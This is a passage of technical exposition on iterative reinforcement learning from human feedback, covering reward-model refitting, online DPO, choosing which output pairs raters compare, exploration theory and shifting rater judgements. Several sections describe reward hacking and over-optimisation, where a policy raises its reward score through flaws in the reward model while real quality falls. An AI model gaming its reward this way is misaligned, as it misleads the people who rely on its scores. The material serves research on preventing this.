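*Over-optimisation* means continuing to raise the reward model's score after behaviour has stopped improving by human judgement. Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeatedly refitting the reward model prevents this. They ran four rounds of batched collection with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model, used in place of human raters, supplied labels for 1,000 prompts per round. They ran most versions eight times.

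| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all labels | All labels worked best |
| Reward function | Latest model; mean score of all rounds' models; lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Original; latest; a mixture of the last round's starting and final weights | The original was most reliable |

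Every method of choosing labels did better than a single round. The first-round policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, while the fourth-round policies' scores stayed above zero. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and every version still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

Using all the labels gave the reward model up to four times as much data in the last round, which probably explains much of its lead. When Wolf and colleagues held the amount of data constant, mixing old and new labels did only slightly better than using new labels alone. But a developer has already paid for the old labels, so it still makes sense to keep them. The simulated raters never changed their criteria, which favours old labels more than a real project might.

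Combining small reward models from several rounds added little. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either the mean or the lowest score gave results close to those from using all the labels. Taking the lowest score only makes sense if the models share a zero point. If one model's scores are all 10 points too high, it never supplies the lowest score and has no influence.

The starting policy matters most for continuous online training, which always continues from the latest policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, policies trained this way never recovered from over-optimisation in the second round. Their outputs had become less varied, and their mean true scores stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Restarting from the original policy removes such damage but also loses any useful progress. The experiment used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). Ackermann and colleagues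 also continued from the latest policy, but with β = 0.05, and their policies kept improving. The stronger penalty may be one reason, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

Restarting training from the original policy requires a reward model that is valid along the whole path from that policy to the best one. A model corrected only on the latest policy's behavior may not be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites an experiment by McKinney and colleagues in which reward models learned online sometimes failed to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's own repaired reward functions generally worked for new policies, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

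### When refitting fails

Refitting can also reinforce an error instead of correcting it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses how a policy influences its own future scores by producing the reward model's training data. Standard training ignores this influence. The policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and the next refit trains mostly on those outputs. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences, the refit may introduce new errors.

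In their simulation, the labels were always correct and the best output was a single point in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small network trained on the 50 latest outputs, with 5 new ones added at each iteration, so its training data covered only the last ten iterations. The policy approached the best point and then drifted away. A larger reward model could substantially reduce the problem, as in the example about answer length.

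Gauthier and colleagues propose correcting each score by the amount that the next refit is likely to change it. The simplest version estimates this change from the last refit. If a response's score has just fallen from 2.5 to 1, it receives a penalty proportional to that drop. They tested a pairwise version on a 1-billion-parameter language model with 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A larger model preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the standard policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated raters' true preferences won 440 to 256, so the practical estimate captures only part of the possible benefit.

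Other recent results disagree about how much refitting can achieve. *CoRe* (2026) argues that reward models for video generation fail mainly because they receive no supervision on the outputs that optimisation creates, so its method continually refits the model on the generator's current samples. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that retraining a reward model on known exploits did not prevent *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward through a flaw in how the reward is measured. In its tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, the reward model's test-set accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Adding separate penalties for bad patterns as they appeared produced better responses, but this method can discourage a pattern only once it is visible.

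Some methods update the reward model without collecting new human feedback. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates it at every training step and also feeds it the policy's internal activations. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses fresh responses and the reward model's own scores for them. One of its simpler baselines treats the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. In the three-answer example, that baseline would label C as better than A and strengthen the original error. These updates may help a reward model generalise from existing feedback, but they add no new evidence of what people want.

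### Training the policy directly on labels

Online DPO updates the policy directly from labels, so it has no stored rewards to relabel, no zero point to fix and no value function to reset. Chen and colleagues show that these updates can also use all the labels collected so far, in a dataset that grows by one pair at each step.

In DPO, the policy's own probabilities act as the reward model, so the reward model still changes whenever the policy does. The developer still has to choose between old and new labels, and a policy trained only on recent ones may lose what it learned from earlier ones. Each label also trains the policy on just two responses, whereas a separate reward model can score any number of unlabelled ones. A DPO policy could score unlabelled responses with its implicit rewards, but training on those rewards with the same β and reference policy would change nothing, because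 the policy is already optimal for them.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an online algorithm that uses a reward model to get more out of human labels. For each of 64 prompts, the algorithm samples 16 responses and uses their scores to select four pairs. At two minutes per comparison, labeling the 256 pairs in one batch would take about 8.5 hours of human work. The team also tried updating the policy without a reward model. The best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but did much worse than the online algorithm, which includes a term to prevent a later collapse. These results come from one team, and another direct method might do better.

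Ackermann and colleagues found more mixed results in experiments with fixed labels. Training against a fixed reward model beat DPO in three of six combinations of task and model and lost in the other three. With their refits, the reward-model approach won all six, though most combinations had only one run. DPO did better than reward models when labels were scarce, and worse when there were more. This is probably because a reward model fitted to few labels has more errors, and training on thousands of unlabelled responses gives the policy many chances to exploit them.

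## Choosing which outputs people compare

A policy produces far more behaviour than people can judge. If a chat assistant writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, there are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs per prompt, or 7,680 in total. At two minutes per comparison, labelling them all would take 256 hours. A platform that collects one comparison per prompt labels less than 1% of these pairs, so the choice of pairs matters.

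The platform first chooses prompts or, for a robot, situations. It then chooses which outputs to consider for each, and finally which two to show a rater. Most research is about this last choice.

### Uncertain scores and divided raters

A label adds little information if the reward model could already predict it. This is a reason to ask raters about pairs with a predicted preference near 50%, as PEBBLE usually does. A prediction may be near 50% because the reward model has been trained on too few labels to predict which output raters prefer, and a few more could fix that. But raters may also be divided on the pair, in which case more labels will be divided too.

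One prediction can't distinguish these cases, but several can. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models fitted to the same labels from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where the labels determine the answer and to differ where they don't. Suppose an ensemble gives these predictions for a walking robot:

| Clips | Recorded | Half the models: first clip preferred | Other half | Mean | Variance |
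|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical steps | Recently | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two different falls | Long ago | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.16 |
| A short and a long stride | Recently | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.04 |
| A stride and a stumble | Recently | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

All the models predict that raters will split evenly over the near-identical steps, so a label on those steps gives no evidence for one model over another. But if both halves of the ensemble start out equally plausible, one label preferring the first fall makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the half that predicted it, and a second such label makes them 81 to 1.

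*Random selection* gives each of the four pairs the same chance. Choosing the pair whose mean prediction is closest to 50% can't distinguish the near-identical steps from the falls or the strides. *Disagreement-based selection*, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, picks the falls because their predictions have the highest variance. *Near-on-policy selection* draws only from recent behaviour, which excludes the falls, and doesn't use the predictions. *Information-directed selection* picks the pair whose label is expected to be most informative. If it measures this by variance and considers only recent behaviour, it picks the short and the long stride.

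*Efficient Exploration at Scale* gives an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The ensemble had not yet trained on any labels, so its variance probably reflected how much the responses differed rather than gaps in the evidence about people's preferences.

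### Informative queries about abandoned behaviour

The falls have the highest variance, but labelling them may not help a robot that no longer falls. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A query can improve the reward model overall but do little for the policy if it concerns behaviour that the current policy rarely produces.

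Random selection from a replay buffer has the same weakness. At the last draw in the front-flip demonstration, the latest 10,000 steps made up about 9% of the buffer. Both clips in a random pair would therefore be recent less than 1% of the time, and 83% of pairs would contain no recent clip. Disagreement-based selection can be worse, because reward models' predictions often differ most on strange early behaviour that few labels cover.

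Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to cross a 10-by-10 square to a goal as quickly as possible, moving up to one unit in each direction per step. They trained it with PEBBLE and compared three ways of choosing clips. Random and disagreement-based selection mostly picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much better when they chose recent clips. The resulting reward model differed from the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly.

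The remedy, which takes little code, is to draw queries from a small buffer that holds only the latest trajectories. Generating new trajectories with the current policy for every query would match its behaviour exactly but require more interaction with the environment. Hu and colleagues also train the policy partly on recent steps, so that its updates concentrate on the behaviour that people have just judged.

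A further experiment tested whether including some older behaviour in the queries would help. On simulated walking and running tasks, performance fell when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole replay buffer instead of from recent behaviour. But a replay buffer contains only what the robot has already done, so this experiment provides little evidence about behaviour it has yet to try.

Rare behaviour can matter a great deal if the next update will make it common. In the earlier three-answer example, sampling from the starting policy would almost never have selected C, the worst answer, for comparison, even though its high score showed that a single update could make it the most common answer. The most useful queries therefore concern behaviour that the policy produces now or is about to produce.

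### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports the largest gain from online collection and query selection among the studies discussed here. The Google DeepMind team trained Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on up to 200,000 prompts with one query each. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for final evaluation.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback replaced human raters. It scored the two responses in each query, the Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores into a probability, and a program drew the choice at random according to that probability. The same simulator evaluated the trained policies by their *win rate*, the average probability that a policy's response would be chosen over the original Gemma model's.

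The team compared four methods, all of which handled prompts in batches of 64:

| Method | Source of each pair | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Fit the reward model to all the labels, then train the policy |
| Periodic | The latest trained policy, replaced every 400 batches | Retrain both models from their starting points on all labels so far |
| Online | Two of 16 responses from the current policy, chosen at random | Adjust both models after every batch |
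| Information-directed | The two of those 16 responses with the highest variance | As in the online method, and also update an ensemble |

The ensemble's 100 members share one large network and together add less than 5% to its parameters. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The trained network learns to compensate for the random one only where there are labels, so the members' predictions stay different elsewhere. This makes all 100 members less likely to agree on a wrong score where there are no labels to correct it.

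For each prompt, the program computes every member's choice probability for all 120 pairs and selects the pair for which those probabilities have the highest variance. The variance of the score differences would be a worse guide. If half the members score one response 6 points above the other and half score it 10 points above, the score differences have a variance of 4. But all members predict that raters will choose that response more than 99.7% of the time, so a label would add almost no information. If the two halves predict differences of −1 and 1, the variance is only 1, but the choice probabilities are 27% and 73%, and a label helps to show which half is more accurate.

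The policy trains on 256 pairs in each batch, including the 64 labelled ones. Another 64 match the highest-scoring response to each of the same prompts with the lowest-scoring one. The rest come from 64 new prompts, each of which supplies two pairs, the top response with the bottom one and the second-highest with the second-lowest. The main reward model scores all the pairs, and the ensemble only chooses the queries.

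If the reward model predicts a 70% chance that one response would win, the training signal is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 for that response and −0.2 for the other. The team found that online training with these signals eventually collapsed. They prevented this by adding a small positive number, called an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal. A nudge of 0.01 would change the signals to +0.21 and −0.19. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

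The information-directed method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels combines the effects of fresh outputs, continual updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Only the comparison with the online method, which uses random pairs, comes close to isolating the effect of pair choice. The information-directed method also outperformed the online method, so pair choice seems to have helped, but it accounts for only part of the reduction.

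The result is also weak evidence about batched collection with short rounds. A period of 400 batches contains 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels the periodic method was still in its first round and had collected no labels on a trained policy. Rounds of 2,000 labels might have closed some of the gap, though each round would have required retraining both models.

The paper's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

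w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's win rate w after n labels, with a and b chosen to match the results. The offline curve would need a billion labels to reach the win rate that the information-directed curve predicts at one million. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the information-directed method's b must be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain would be about 230. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond its data.

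Using one simulator for training and evaluation also favours methods that learn its preferences quickly, even preferences that people don't share. The simulator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and fatigue doesn't affect its labels. The tenfold saving is therefore good evidence that the algorithm learns a complex but stable set of preferences efficiently. It is unknown whether people's labels would give the same saving.

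### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting which pairs of outputs to compare gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing pairs at random, and made each cycle of querying and updating take about 20 times as long. The experiments used online DPO to train four language models of up to 7 billion parameters on prompts that tested helpfulness, harmlessness and general instruction-following. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels.

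But their selection method differs from Google DeepMind's. It first takes the prompts with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are, and then the pairs from those prompts with the largest gap between the implicit rewards. Varied responses don't always mean that preferences are uncertain, because there may be many equally good ways to write a poem. A large gap means that the policy already favours one response strongly, so it learns much from a label only if that preference is wrong. The experiment is evidence against this method, but it doesn't test selection by an ensemble.

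Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the current policy's outputs are already informative. Results in earlier sections support this, since fresh outputs often helped without any selection. Selection did seem to help one model, Gemma-2B. When it trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, the score changed by less than half a point. The standard deviations for random pairs were 14 to 16 points, so a few collapsed runs probably account for most of the difference.

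A win rate alone is a poor test of selection. In the experiments with the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points. The twentyfold increase in computing time matters less with human raters. If a cycle takes 5 seconds of computing with randomly chosen outputs and 100 seconds with selection, the extra time may be small beside the hours that people spend on the labels, though selection still has to make those hours more productive.

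A sampler can also aim to make training converge faster rather than to save labels. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how quickly DPO's implicit rewards approach the true ones. If z is the difference between two responses' scores, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at z is

1 / (2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)).

The logistic curve that converts a score difference z into a predicted preference probability has a slope of 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.045 at z = 3. An error in a large score difference therefore changes the predicted probability very little, and DPO corrects it slowly. Shi and colleagues propose mixing uniformly drawn pairs with pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring response. In the ideal version, each pair's total weight is 2 + exp(z) + exp(−z), which is the reciprocal of the slope, so the product of the two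 is always 1.

Shi and colleagues prove that with uniform sampling, the error after T updates is at most 0.588^T. With the mixed sampler, each new error is roughly proportional to the square of the last. Without the constants, an error of 0.1 would shrink to 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001. The proof assumes a separate adjustable number for every response and exact knowledge of how often raters prefer each one. With noisy estimates, the error shrinks more slowly and only to about the level of the noise. They also report that a practical version improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on one dataset and 5.4% on another.

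This sampler favors pairs with large score differences, whereas PEBBLE's favors those with predicted preferences near 50%. PEBBLE's is designed to get the most information from each new label, while Shi and colleagues assume in their proof that preferences are known and analyze how fast the policy can fit them. Google DeepMind's algorithm uses both ideas by collecting labels for the pairs with the most uncertain outcome, then training the policy largely on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

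### The dispute over deliberate exploration

Google DeepMind's algorithm selects among responses that the policy has already generated. Researchers disagree about whether training should also encourage the policy to generate responses whose value is uncertain. A *greedy* method fits the reward model, computes the best policy for the model's scores under the KL penalty, and collects the next labels on that policy's outputs. These outputs still vary because the policy samples at random, but the method doesn't favor uncertain responses. An *optimistic* method gives uncertain responses extra credit so that the policy generates them and raters can judge them.

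Theorists compare such methods by *regret*, the total amount by which the policies used over T rounds fall short of the best one. If a method never finds the best response, its regret grows in proportion to T.

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan support optimism but show that it fails if the platform compares the wrong pairs. Suppose one response is good, with a true score of 1, two are bad, with scores of 0, and the starting policy is equally likely to produce each. An existing optimistic method draws both responses in a pair from its current policy, so the first pair has a 44% chance of leaving out the good response. The method then has no information about how the good response compares with the bad ones, and it can give a bad response the highest possible score and the good one the lowest.

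If the highest possible score is 10 times β, the next policy gives the good response a probability below 0.005%. Raters then keep comparing the two bad responses, and those comparisons can't show that a better one exists. Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, the policy stays at least half a point below the best for about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing each new response with one from the original policy works poorly when the original policy nearly always gives a terrible response, because almost anything beats it. The labels then don't show whether a new response is excellent or 2 points worse, although raters who compared two such responses directly would choose the excellent one 88% of the time.

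Li and Yan therefore draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, which improves over time and so remains useful for comparison. They prove that regret then grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. For small β this is close to the square root of T, and the bound avoids the exponential factors in earlier guarantees. However, the proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and it assumes that the original policy does not strongly favour responses that people dislike. The bound also grows at least with the square of the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for free text.

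*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that explores without optimism. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, initially based on any offline labels. In each round it draws two reward functions, computes the best policy for each and asks a rater to compare one trajectory from each policy. The policies behave alike where the evidence is strong but may differ where it is weak, which lets the rater see what each reward function would lead to. This addresses the problem with answer C, because a reward function that scored C highly would produce a policy that gives it.

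The distribution also accounts for the rater's competence, with one number for how consistently the rater applies a standard and another for how close that standard is to the true reward. The practical version did better than existing methods in tests on simulated tasks and image generation. The exact algorithm has to work out two complete policies for every query, which would take far too much computation for a large language model.

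Other theorists argue that no deliberate exploration is needed. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a greedy method's regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Their argument relies on the KL penalty, which makes the policy explore without any bonus for uncertainty. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy never changes a response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 1, a response with a starting probability of 25% can't fall below 9%, so raters will keep seeing it.

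The regret bound becomes uninformative when the penalty is weak, because it contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1. After 20,000 rounds with β = 0.1, this factor times the logarithm of the number of rounds is about 218,000, while a policy that fell a full point short in every round would lose only 20,000. The method may still work well with a weak penalty.

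Wu and colleagues assume that the reward model can represent people's true preferences. This rules out cases like the earlier example, where a straight line had to describe people's preference for 300-word answers. Their method also draws one response in every pair from the original policy. In simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, the greedy and optimistic methods learned at similar rates, though the greedy method had slightly more regret. The theory is most favourable to greedy sampling in this kind of setting.

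Kang reaches a stronger conclusion in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* by changing what counts as a mistake. His measure, *temperature-zero regret*, depends only on the response that the reward model ranks first. It doesn't penalize wrong probabilities for other responses, or wrong responses that the policy shows to raters during training. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online training stays below a fixed limit however long training runs.

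The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all others by some minimum margin, under every reward function the model might learn. This is hard to satisfy with free text, where "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." may be equally good. Under the same assumptions, Kang also proves that the expected error falls exponentially with the number of offline labels, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer online collection.

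The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Li and Yan's first example and the bound of Wu and colleagues both contain an exponential in 1/β. When the KL penalty is strong, the policy keeps producing a wide range of responses, and greedy sampling is enough. When the penalty is weak, a good response can become so rare that raters may never see it, so deliberate exploration can help more. Google DeepMind's experiment does not settle the question, because its policy receives no bonus for uncertainty. Its KL penalty is also measured against a moving average of recent policies, whereas both greedy proofs require a fixed reference.

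### Choosing prompts

Google DeepMind's algorithm makes one query for every prompt, and the team names prompt selection as future work. *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a simple selection rule for online DPO, with a reward model in place of raters. Generating responses took 72% of the time in this system and scoring them took 0.1%, so the researchers generated new responses only for the prompts whose existing responses scored lowest, and reused old responses for the rest. Training was 1.27 to 1.56 times as fast as with new responses for every prompt, and the resulting policies were about as good. Choosing the same number of prompts at random gave worse results.

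Chen and colleagues based the rule on the finding that, in one round, the lower-scoring half of the prompts produced 69% of the next round's improvement. Part of that improvement may be due to chance. A prompt can fall in the lower half because the policy happened to generate a poor response, and its next response will then usually be better even without training.

The rule would also be risky for choosing what people label. If the reward model scores a bad response too highly, the rule treats that prompt as finished and keeps the response. In the three-answer example, it would send raters the prompts that had produced A or B, but not those that had produced C. A platform should therefore also send some high-scoring responses to its human raters.

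### The costs of selection

Selected pairs may take longer to judge than random ones. Two responses that differ clearly in quality are easy to compare, but two long and plausible arguments for different conclusions may require careful checking. Suppose random pairs take two minutes and selected pairs take four. A group of 50 raters would then produce 750 labels an hour instead of 1,500, and each label would have to be twice as informative for selection to match random sampling. Hard comparisons are also more tiring, and raters make more mistakes on close ones. Counting only labels misses these effects, so a fairer experiment would also report rating time and pay.

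A pair with high ensemble variance may be easy or hard for people to compare. Pairs are ideal when the variance is high because the reward model has never seen such responses, but any rater could choose between them in seconds. With other pairs, raters may be unable to tell which of two technical answers is correct, and a platform that keeps selecting such pairs will collect mostly noise. The Google DeepMind team expects comparisons to become too difficult for people as responses grow more complex, and suggests that an AI system could help by giving reasons that raters can check.

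Agnihotri and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches, which makes it hard to choose each query based on the previous answer. If a platform selects the 1,000 highest-variance pairs all at once, hundreds may involve the same unfamiliar policy behavior, for which a few labels could have been enough. Google DeepMind's algorithm limits this redundancy by taking one pair from each of 64 different prompts and updating the ensemble before the next batch.

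Labels on selected pairs also don't represent ordinary use. Suppose 5% of an assistant's conversations concern medicine, but the ensemble disagrees about them so often that they make up 40% of the comparisons people label. A reward model fitted to these labels may be better on medicine and worse elsewhere, and the average preference in the dataset doesn't reflect what users would choose overall. Reweighting can't correct this if the sampler always picks the highest-ranked pair.

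A simple safeguard is to choose some queries at random from the current policy's outputs. If 6 of every 64 queries are random, a run of 20,000 labels includes about 1,900 of them. If the reward model is wrong on 13% of ordinary pairs, that sample estimates the error rate with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, provided the model changes little during the run. If the model does change, the platform can compare successive groups of random queries instead. The random pairs can also help train the reward model because they come from the current policy, unlike the old clips that lowered performance in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

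## How raters' judgements change during training

Raters watch the policy for hours or weeks, and what they have already seen can change how they judge the next output. The methods for choosing queries don't account for this, because they treat each label as a noisy measurement of a fixed preference. When labels shift during training, the platform needs a way to distinguish changes in the policy from changes in how raters judge it.

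### The same step, praised and criticised

Feedback is *policy-dependent* if people judge the same action differently depending on how well the policy usually behaves. A trainer may praise a clumsy step by a robot that has so far only fallen over, then criticise the same step once the robot can walk.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Crowdworkers had to train it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They rated every step on a slider from punishment to praise, coded as −50 to 50. The researchers told participants beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good". The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a long detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted path. Each dog behaved this way for two episodes, and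 in the third every dog took the detour.

The first step of that third episode was therefore identical for everyone. People who had watched the bad dog gave it a mean rating of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had watched the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had watched the good one. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So the dog's history affected whether people praised or punished the step. Because the study compared different people, it does not show one person's standards rising over time. The dog's description, as well as its behaviour, may have influenced the ratings.

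MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total expected when the policy chooses the action itself. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest path 10. For a dog that always crosses the green squares, V is 0 and the detour has an advantage of +6. For a dog that always takes the shortest path, V is 10 and the detour has an advantage of −4. The formula also predicts that praise fades as a habit forms. If the dog takes the shortest path 90% of the time and the detour otherwise, V is 9.6, so the shortest path has an advantage of only 0.4.

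The alright dog doesn't fit this account. It always took the detour, so the detour's advantage was 0, yet its trainers gave the lowest mean rating. They may have been punishing it for not improving. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that feedback depends on the policy than that it follows the advantage formula.

### TAMER and COACH

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A program learns to predict the trainer's feedback from the situation and the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects. With nine human trainers, TAMER agents cleared an average of 66 lines of Tetris by their third game. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as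 the agent improves, so they recommended learning methods that can follow a changing target.

COACH, the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, treats feedback as an advantage and uses it to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size and f is the feedback. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If f equals the advantage, the updates on average follow the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, and the policy converges to a local optimum.

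TAMER and COACH respond differently to weak praise. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 6 for staying still and 4 for moving forward. The robot stays still and the trainer gives it +1. With a step size of 0.5, TAMER lowers its prediction by half the error of 5, to 3.5, so next time the robot moves forward. Under COACH, the same +1 makes staying still more likely. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced TAMER's failure on a real robot. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying beside a ball, and later a single reward for staying there made it drive off.

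People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event. This robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so raters pressed the button in response to an action taken 6 to 24 steps earlier. COACH applies the feedback to the action six steps back and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. TAMER divides the credit among recent actions.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and the three simpler ones with TAMER. The only trainer was a co-author whose tactics suited COACH, so this demonstration is not a fair comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage.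 They proved that a modified version converges for this and two other kinds of feedback.

A platform needs to know what kind of feedback its raters give. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that the kind may vary between tasks and trainers, and that instructions can alter it. A rater who isn't told whether to answer "Is this good walking?" or "Is this better than usual?" may drift from one question to the other.

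### What comparisons cancel out

Asking raters to compare two outputs avoids part of this problem. The shortest path's advantage is 4 points higher than the detour's whichever dog is walking, because V cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A rater who becomes stricter about everything can still choose the same clip from a pair, but will give lower marks on platforms that collect ratings of single outputs.

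A change in what raters care about can reverse their preference between two answers. Suppose a rater scores each answer by multiplying its accuracy by a weight and adding its fluency. Answer A has a fluency of 3 and an accuracy of 1, and answer B has a fluency of 2 and an accuracy of 2.5. With a weight of 0.5, A wins by 3.5 to 3.25. After weeks of reading confident mistakes, the rater might double the weight to 1, and then B wins by 4.5 to 4.

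Some episodes of behaviour are too different to compare easily. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated house, where no two five-minute episodes were much alike. Raters marked the moments in each recording when the agent moved towards or away from its goal, about 14 per episode. The reward model learned to score the episode higher after a positive mark than before it. Each mark compares the agent only with itself a moment earlier, but the rater still decides how much progress deserves a mark, and that threshold may rise as the agent improves.

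### Four causes of changing labels

Suppose raters agree with the reward model's predictions on 73% of queries in the first week and 60% in the sixth. There are at least four possible causes:

- better outputs: the policy no longer makes obvious mistakes, so the two outputs in a pair are closer in quality;
- changed standards: raters expect more, or care about different qualities;
- fatigue or practice: raters keep the same standard but apply it with less care or more skill;
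- a changed rater pool: different people are answering.

The amount of feedback trainers give can't show on its own whether their judgements depend on the agent's current policy. Earlier studies found that trainers gave less feedback as training went on, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that either policy-dependent feedback or fatigue could explain this. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't get any better.

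Three kinds of extra query help to separate the causes. A *repeated query* shows a rater a pair that the same person judged earlier. A *fixed reference pair* stays the same throughout training, and many raters judge it. *Overlapping raters* judge the same pair during the same period. If only one thing has changed, the expected results are:

| What changed | Repeated queries | Fixed reference pairs | Overlapping raters |
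|---|---|---|---|
| Better outputs | Same answers | Same answers | Less agreement on current pairs |
| Changed standards | Answers switch, mostly in one direction | Average answer shifts | No sign if everyone shifts together |
| Fatigue or practice | Answers become less or more consistent | Answers become less or more consistent | Less or more agreement |
| Changed pool | Same answers from those who stayed | Average answer may shift | Old and new raters may disagree |

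Raters may remember a pair and repeat their old answer, which can hide a change in their judgement. Practice can also look like a change of standards, because a rater who has learned to spot invented citations will switch answers in one direction. Asking raters for their reasons may distinguish the two. Fatigue is easier to isolate if the platform shows reference pairs at random points in a session, because its effect should grow during the session and ease after a break, while a new standard should persist.

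Answers to reference pairs need to be separated by rater, or a change of raters will look like a change in the original raters' judgements. Having two groups rate the same items shows whether they disagree, but not which group is right, and it requires extra labels. Abramson and colleagues had an average of 1.2 raters per episode, so at most one episode in five had a second rater. Old reference pairs also can't show how raters judge a kind of behaviour that the policy has only just learned.

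### Close pairs and careless raters

Raters can agree less often as a policy improves, even if they are as careful as before, because its outputs may become closer in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of raters choose the better answer when the score gap is 1, but only 55% do when it is 0.2. Two independent raters will then agree 61% of the time in the first case (0.73² + 0.27²) and 50.5% in the second. If the policy improves until most of its pairs have a gap of about 0.2, agreement falls almost to chance, and a platform that dismissed raters for disagreeing would lose good ones.

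Taking a majority vote is an expensive remedy. If each rater is right with probability p, the number of votes needed for the majority to be right with 95% probability is roughly

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

The formula is a normal approximation, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail. It gives about 10 votes for a gap of 1 (an exact calculation gives 11) and 270 for a gap of 0.2. At two minutes per comparison, the first pair takes about 20 minutes of work and the second takes nine hours.

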